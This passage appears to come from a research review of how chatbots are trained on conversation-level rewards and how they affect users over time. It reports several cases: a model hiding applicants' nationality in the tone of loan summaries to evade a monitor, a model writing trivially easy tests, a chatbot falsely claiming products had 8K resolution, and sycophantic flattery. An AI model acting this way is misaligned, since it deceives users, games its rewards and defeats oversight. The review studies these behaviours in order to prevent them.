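Kong and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on social tasks such as negotiation, after first having it imitate conversations by GPT-4-turbo. The table gives its scores for reaching its goal, out of 10, and an average that also includes scores for the relationship between the speakers:

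| Training after imitation | Unit compared | Goal, talking to itself | Goal, talking to GPT-4o | Average of all scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 7.81 | 7.53 | 5.16 |
| DPO | One turn | 7.95 | 7.80 | 5.34 |
| ETO | Whole conversation | 8.29 | 8.02 | 5.45 |
| DMPO | Whole conversation | 8.28 | 8.00 | 5.43 |
| SDPO | Segment | 8.56 | 8.13 | 5.63 |

Segments did best, followed by whole conversations and then single turns. The order was the same on average with Mistral, another open-weight model. But the advantages were modest, and each figure comes from a single test run. GPT-4o provided the scores, found the errors and selected the segments, so the trained model may have learned GPT-4o's preferences. Kong and colleagues say that GPT-4o's scores on these two measures closely match people's.

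All these methods also made the chatbot write more, according to the *SDPO* preprint, and judges often favour longer text. When the researchers ended conversations after ten turns to make the amounts of text similar, the segment method still scored higher than the other multi-turn methods.

Even the single-turn method used the score of the finished conversation to determine which reply was better, so these results don't compare ratings of turns with ratings of conversations. They suggest that, once a judge has compared two outcomes, it helps to train on the few turns that produced the difference.

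### Rewarding a reply for what follows

Another way to use conversation-level judgements is to reward a single reply for what it leads to. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, simulate several possible continuations of the conversation after each candidate reply, with GPT-4o-mini playing the user. The reply's reward is the average score of the resulting conversations:

reward = average of (task success − length penalty + interactivity)

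Task success measures how well the final result matches a reference, such as a correct solution to a maths problem. The length penalty increases with the amount of text, up to a maximum of 1, and a model judge scores interactivity from 0 to 1. If only task success counted, the clarifying question in the speech example would get a reward of 0.8 and the immediate answer 0.5, reversing the order of their turn scores.

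This also happened in a real example. A simulated user asked for a function that splits a text file into words. The untrained model wrote one at once but also removed punctuation and common words, which the user hadn't requested. The trained model first asked which tool to use and how to handle errors. Wu and colleagues scored both replies in several ways:

| Reward | Preferred reply |
|---|---|
| Judge's rating of immediate helpfulness | Answering at once |
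| Immediate task success | Neither, since one was wrong and the other had no solution yet |
| Immediate task success, length and interactivity | Asking, by a little |
| Average score after simulated future turns | Asking, by a lot |

They then trained Llama-3.1-8B on three tasks and compared it with the original model, both with and without an instruction to ask questions:

| Task and measure | Original model | Told to ask questions | CollabLLM |
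|---|---|---|---|
| Writing: overlap with a target article | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Programming: solutions that pass tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Maths: correct answers | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |

Wu and colleagues describe this as an average improvement of 18.5%, but that figure is relative to low starting scores. The absolute gains over the better of the two baselines are between 1.8 and 4 points. On the writing task, they also trained versions on immediate rewards only. These did worse than versions that looked ahead, which is more direct evidence that considering future turns helps. Looking two turns ahead balanced quality and cost well.

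The training also made the chatbot ask for unnecessary clarification more often. On a separate set of questions, it asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16% for the original model, but answered only 72% of the clear ones directly, down from 90%. By these figures, it would choose the right action more often than the original model only if about a third or more of users' questions were ambiguous.

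In the best test of whether people like the result, 201 online workers each wrote a document with one of the three assistants. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with CollabLLM, and people spent 10.4% less time than with the original model. Ratings of the original model fell in later turns, while ratings of CollabLLM rose. Some people complained that CollabLLM asked for information they had already given. The study didn't include a chatbot trained on immediate rewards, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from looking ahead.

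### Dividing one rating among the turns

A developer may have only one rating for each conversation, with no way to restart the conversation or simulate how it could have gone differently. Shani and colleagues relate their work to research on this problem, in which a learning system sees only the total reward for a sequence of actions. If the total is the sum of a separate reward for each action, comparing many sequences can reveal what each action contributes.

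For example, if conversations with two direct answers get a 6, each answer is worth 3. If conversations with a clarifying question and then an answer get an 8, the question is worth 5. Training could then use these values as turn rewards, although the raters scored only whole conversations.

This method's weakness is that it assumes the values of turns add up. A question worth 5 before an answer may be worth nothing after it, and a second question may only annoy the user. Contradictions are even harder to divide between turns, because neither of two conflicting replies is wrong on its own. A more flexible model could account for the conversation's history, but it would need many more rated conversations to separate the possible combinations. InterMT has both turn and conversation ratings, so researchers could check whether rewards inferred from the conversation ratings match the turn ratings.

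### The safety case for short horizons

Training on outcomes can reward plans that nobody intended. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system to earn more reward, can lead to reward hacking, where the system gets a high reward for behaviour its designers don't want. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, are concerned with hacks that need several steps, because each step can look harmless and an early step can make later ones harder to assess. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, removes the reward for such plans:

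- ordinary training: choose the action with the highest immediate reward + expected later rewards;
- MONA: choose the action with the highest immediate reward + overseer's approval.

The overseer, a person or a model, bases approval on how useful it expects the action to be later, not on what actually happens. The system can therefore learn to ask clarifying questions if the overseer expects them to help, but it gains nothing from preparing a later trick that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues prove that this removes the incentive to influence later states and rewards, though not the incentive to mislead the overseer about the current action.

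In one experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash first summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan using only the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality didn't catch this. With MONA, nationality had no effect on the decisions.

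In another experiment, the model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but very simple tests that were easy to pass. The model trained this way earned more reward than the MONA version but did worse on thorough tests that it hadn't written. Both versions were rewarded in the same way for each step and differed only in whether the reward for the second step also influenced the first.

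The protection disappears if approval depends on outcomes. In the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's judgement with the result of letting a fixed copy of the model make the decision. The model again learned to convey nationality through tone. CollabLLM's reward is similar because it scores simulated continuations. A chatbot trained this way could learn, for example, to ask questions that the simulated user can answer only because its instructions summarise the target article. Wu and colleagues' results don't show that this happened, but their reward wouldn't prevent it.

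A system trained with MONA can learn only those long-term strategies that its overseer recognises as good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo, which experts first thought was a mistake. An overseer would probably not have approved it. Results from Shani and colleagues give a rough idea of how much this limitation reduces performance in conversation. Like MONA's overseer, their turn-level judge had to predict how a reply would affect the whole lesson, and chatbots trained on its choices usually lost to those trained on complete lessons. But they didn't test whether training on complete lessons also led to more reward hacking.

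MONA doesn't prevent hacks that take only one step, such as telling users what they want to hear. A model may also pursue long plans for reasons unrelated to this training. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time and recommended better monitoring first. They intended MONA for future systems whose plans people can't evaluate.

Even an accurate forecast may not be enough if it gets too little weight. In the speech example, if an overseer adds the chance of success to the first reply's score, both options get 1.3. Training favours the question only if the forecast has more weight than the immediate score.

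The evidence that judges do better on turns also doesn't show that they can make such forecasts, because InterMT's annotators and judges rated the quality of replies, not how useful the replies would be later. Before relying on a judge's foresight, developers could test it by asking the judge which of two replies will lead to success, then continuing both conversations and checking how often the judge was right. To keep MONA's protection, they would have to use the results only to assess the judge, not to reward the chatbot.

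A training step can cover more than one turn. Farquhar and colleagues advise making it the largest unit that the overseer can evaluate accurately. If people can reliably assess three turns together, a developer could reward segments of that length, as long as the overseer approves each one without seeing how the conversation ends.

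## Effects that appear after the conversation ends

A judge could match the verdicts people give at the end of every conversation and still miss what they value later. People give those verdicts before they have tried the advice, so their ratings partly reflect how well they expect it to work. The conversation may also change what a person wants, and so the standard they rate it by. Experiments show clearly that early ratings can favour a chatbot that misleads people. The evidence on effects over weeks or months is weaker, and most measured differences are small.

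### Ratings before and after the outcome

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied chatbots that advise shoppers. The chatbot can see the prices and features of three products. The shopper needs a particular feature, such as 8K resolution in a television, but can't see the products' features. A rating at the end of the chat depends on what the shopper expects from the purchase, and the chatbot has just shaped that expectation.

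Suppose a television that meets the requirement is worth 1 to the shopper, one that doesn't is worth −1, and buying nothing is worth 0. If the chance of getting a suitable television is 30%, buying is worth −0.4 on average, so the shopper should leave. If the chatbot convinces the shopper that the chance is 90%, the shopper expects a value of 0.8 and gives a high rating, and training on that rating rewards the chatbot for exaggerating.

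Liang and colleagues' method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS), delays the rating until after the shopper decides. A language model then simulates the result, such as whether the television has 8K resolution, and the evaluator rates the chat knowing that result. The simulation can contain errors, but the chatbot gains nothing by trying to distort it if the simulating model doesn't see the chat.

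Llama models were trained on either immediate or hindsight feedback, with a larger Llama model as the evaluator. With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while the real value of the shoppers' choices fell below zero. One chatbot trained this way claimed that two of three televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. The one trained with hindsight feedback said that none of the three had it.

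Liang and colleagues then tested two trained chatbots on 200 people, 100 for each. Participants asked about the products, decided whether to buy and rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Finally, buyers could keep the product or return it, which served as the measure of regret:

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
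|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real value of the choice, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots' first ratings differ by 0.05, with a standard error of about 0.14. A judge that reproduced these ratings perfectly would therefore have found the chatbots about equally good, although one of them led most of its buyers to a purchase they regretted.

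The purchases were imaginary, and "hindsight" meant learning one more fact rather than living with a television for a year. People who didn't buy anything learned no new facts, so a shopper whom the chatbot had talked out of a good purchase had no reason to lower the rating. The decisive fact was in the product list from the start, so a judge with access to that list could have caught the false claim before anyone bought anything.

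RLHS seems to contradict MONA, which rewards an overseer's forecast instead of the outcome. But the forecasters in Liang and colleagues' experiment were shoppers who couldn't see the products' features, and an overseer with the product list would be much harder to mislead. The two methods conflict more over advice that nobody can check in advance, such as whether to change careers.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

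In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that led ChatGPT to flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable replies. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

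Before OpenAI released the GPT-4o update, its standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the release process included no test for sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the users' reactions and released the update. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

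OpenAI's account gives no figures on how users fared afterwards, so the case is better evidence about ratings than about later harm. The fault was also visible in the replies. Testers had sensed a problem after talking to the model, and a judge asked specifically about flattery might have found it too. OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let such problems block a release even when user tests look good. The sycophancy tests could catch flattery, but they wouldn't measure how months of conversation affect users.

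### Replies that people like

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. One version of the chatbot endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do, and the other was not sycophantic. On seven-point scales, people who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves 1.03 points more in the right than people who talked to the other version, and 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated the quality of its replies 0.46 points higher, according to Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint.

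The experiment measured intentions right after the chat, so it doesn't show whether fewer people later apologised. It also didn't independently assess who was at fault, and for someone who had done nothing wrong, feeling more confident and apologising less could be a good result.

Two further experiments used imaginary disputes in which an online community had judged the person to be in the wrong. Sycophantic replies reduced willingness to make amends by 1.34 points in one and 1.04 in the other. But the replies in the comparison groups agreed with the community, so criticism in those groups may explain some of the difference.

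Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, separated the two by adding a neutral chatbot. They assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters over three weeks. The researchers chose topics where uncritical approval could do harm, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship.

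After each conversation, people who used the sycophantic chatbot felt more understood and found the chat more helpful than people who used the neutral one. But over the three weeks, they were less satisfied with their dealings with other people (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). A judge that predicted the ratings of each conversation would have chosen the sycophantic chatbot, and it couldn't have detected the lower satisfaction from any transcript.

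That difference is only a fifth of a standard deviation, and the researchers had registered the measure as exploratory. Three of their four main outcomes showed no significant difference: how understood people felt by others, how intellectually humble they were, and whether they rated themselves above average. On the fourth, people who used the sycophantic version were 0.37 points closer to preferring the chatbot over friends and family for advice. They spent as much time with others as the neutral group did, so if the effect is real, it was on how people felt about their relationships.

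### Weeks and months of use

Longer trials don't show a consistent harm or benefit. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text or one of two styles of voice, and to one of three kinds of topic. On average, people became slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less. Every group used a chatbot, so the season or holidays could explain both changes.

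People who used ChatGPT more each day ended the study lonelier and more dependent on it. But they chose how long to talk, so loneliness may have led to heavier use rather than the reverse. The randomised comparisons, which avoid this problem, showed differences of at most about a tenth of a point in loneliness and dependence. However, Fang and colleagues adjusted these comparisons for time spent chatting, which itself depended on the assigned version, and adjusting for something the treatment has changed can distort the estimate of its effect.

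Another possible measure is whether people act on the advice, though this doesn't show whether the advice improves their well-being. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, ran a trial with 2,302 people in the UK. Of those who spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, 75% later reported following its advice. The researchers asked them two weeks afterwards, according to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*, and the figure was still 60% for serious problems and high-stakes advice. But the trial found no significant long-term effect on well-being compared with casual conversation, according to the paper's summary.

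Chatbots can also help. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a randomised trial of a well-being app, students' loneliness and sense of belonging improved slightly relative to the comparison group. *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025) found that talking to a chatbot improved people's mood more than journaling did, but left open whether the improvement lasts.

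Some effects may appear only with repeated use. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) tested chatbots that sought a relationship with the user to different degrees. The degree affected whether people said goodbye to the chatbot after a month of use, but not after a single exposure. The study treats saying goodbye as a sign of attachment. People weren't randomly assigned to a single exposure or a month of use, so other differences between the groups may have contributed.

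Studies that follow people for longer have their own problems. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed users of Character.AI, a service for talking to fictional characters, twice about a year apart. It reports that sustained companionship with chatbots predicted less contact with people and, through that, lower well-being. However, nobody assigned the participants to use the service, and only 439 of 1,182 answered the second survey. The study's statistical correction for dropouts depends on assumptions about why people left.

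### When the conversation changes what people want

The shoppers in Liang and colleagues' experiment had the same requirement before and after the purchase. The only change was that they learned whether the product met it. A later verdict is harder to interpret if the person's standard has also changed.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe a woman called Alice who asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that request and order fast food. If developers had trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, it might have learned to soothe her worries about her health, because that would satisfy her more than constant encouragement to eat well. Alice would be truly satisfied, so a follow-up survey would record a success, although the Alice who made the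 first request might have been horrified.

Most training methods assume that a person has one fixed reward function, which assigns a value to each thing the system does. Carroll and colleagues let it depend on θ, the person's preferences, beliefs and emotions at a given time, and they let the system's actions change θ. The value of an interaction is then

U = R_θ(step 1) + R_θ(step 2) + … + R_θ(step n)

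The formula can't be used until someone decides which θ applies at each step. In their second example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He dislikes this at first and rates it −100, but the first exposure turns him into a believer, who rates it +100. If doing nothing is worth 0, three rounds of conspiracy theories have these values:

| Whose judgement counts | Value of three rounds |
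|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 |
| Bob as he is when each round begins | −100 + 100 + 100 = +100 |
| Bob as he is at the end | +100 + 100 + 100 = +300 |

The numbers alone can't show that the first row is right. They could also describe a teenager who hates piano lessons and grows up to love playing, and in that case many people would side with the later self. The choice therefore has to come from a view about which kinds of influence are legitimate.

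Each choice can also go wrong. If Bob starts out believing in conspiracy theories, a system that follows his initial preferences will keep him believing in them. Carroll and colleagues also describe Derek, who wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life. A system that follows his initial ambition would push him into that life and keep him there.

Using only people's final preferences rewards any influence that leaves them content. Carroll and colleagues consider ordinary training on human feedback close to this approach. Raters compare replies after reading them, so a reply can win by flattering the rater or sounding authoritative. RLHS corrects a rater's mistaken beliefs about the outcome, but it wouldn't help with Alice, whose later approval is sincere.

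A third candidate is the informed self, the person as they would be if they knew all the relevant facts and reasoned without bias. This works well for the television but less well for Bob, because the believer thinks he is the informed one, and someone else would have to overrule him. Carroll and colleagues treat this option as choosing one privileged reward function, which requires a moral judgement before training begins.

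They also propose a cautious rule that lets a system influence a person only if every version of that person would find the result at least as good as having no system. For Bob, the only permitted action is to do nothing. They compare eight rules in all and find that each either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be useful.

A short planning horizon doesn't solve the problem either, because misleading headlines get clicks immediately and lose readers' trust only later. A system with a longer horizon can account for that loss, but it can also find slower ways to change people.

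### The user's verdict and the danger of paternalism

One reason to accept the user's verdict at the time is that the user bears the consequences. Users also know their own priorities, and someone who has had a terrible day may want comfort more than an accurate account of their mistakes. In another of Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments, 500 people tried sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They often chose it because they felt it understood them best, which is apparently what many of them wanted. They cited useful advice about as often as people who chose the other chatbots.

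A developer that overrules these users needs its own theory of what is good for them, which may be wrong or may suit the developer's business. Choosing which later outcome to measure also requires such a theory. Researchers who measure users' satisfaction with their relationships assume that it matters to a good life, but some users may care more about a quiet evening. Alice's assistant would be treating her like a child if it refused to order her dinner because of something she said months ago.

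The case for using ratings made in hindsight is strongest when the chatbot controlled the facts. Telling a shopper that the television lacks 8K resolution doesn't overrule them, because they still give the second rating themselves. The people who preferred the sycophantic chatbot had also spent only three turns with each version, so they couldn't have based their choice on what happens over weeks.

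But ratings made in hindsight can be unfair to good advice. A plan with an 80% chance of success fails one time in five, and the people for whom it fails may blame the advice. Averaging over many users reduces this problem, but it doesn't show how the rejected option would have turned out, so later ratings need a comparison group.

The user's later verdict on a false claim about a product deserves more weight, because the user has the same goal and better information. There is little reason to overrule the user on a matter of taste, such as whether to have a comforting chat. Alice's case fits neither description. She could decide in advance how long her instruction should last and how she may cancel it, which leaves the decision with her rather than the developer. Her earlier decision would still limit her later choices to some extent.

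### Remembering what users prefer

Some benchmarks of "long-horizon preference following" test how well a model uses a long history of past conversations, not whether its answers benefit the user later. In *Towards Natural Personalization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) created 100 fictional users with 1,300 preferences. Most of these preferences are stated or implied in the user's past conversations, and the model has to infer the rest from related ones. The longest histories contain about 247,000 tokens. The model then answers a question where one of the preferences is relevant, such as a request for food recommendations, and a judge scores whether the answer is useful and takes the preference into account.

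Models did worse when the history was longer or the preference was less explicit. These results are useful evidence about memory and inference, and a better transcript judge could improve the test because the relevant facts are in the text. But the benchmark treats the user's preference as the correct answer. An assistant could get full marks for remembering that a user likes risky investments, whether or not the next one causes them serious financial harm.

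### What a better judge could find

Some of the problems in these studies are visible in the conversation, and others require information from people later:

| Problem | Could a better transcript judge find it? | What else is needed |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot makes a false claim about a product | Yes, with access to the facts | Nothing, if the product data are correct |
| The chatbot flatters the user or ignores the other side of a conflict | Often, if asked about it | The other person's account, if the user's is misleading |
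| The advice doesn't work for this user | Only if the flaw is foreseeable | A later report of what the user did and what happened |
| Repeated use makes people lonelier or more dependent | It may find warning signs | A randomised comparison over weeks or months |
| The chatbot changes what the user wants | It may find signs of pressure | Preferences recorded before and after, and a decision about whose judgement counts |

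Follow-up data are expensive because the effects are small. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation, like the one in social satisfaction, researchers would need about 390 people in each group to stay until the end. A company with millions of users could easily recruit that many, but a university team would struggle to repeat the trial for every new model.

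Developers may not need a new trial for every model if earlier trials show which features of a conversation lead to harm. In an exploratory analysis, Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person in a conflict or consider that person's perspective. A judge can check for these omissions in any transcript. If trials confirmed that these omissions make people less likely to repair their relationships, developers could use the judge to screen new models and repeat the trials occasionally to check that the link still holds.
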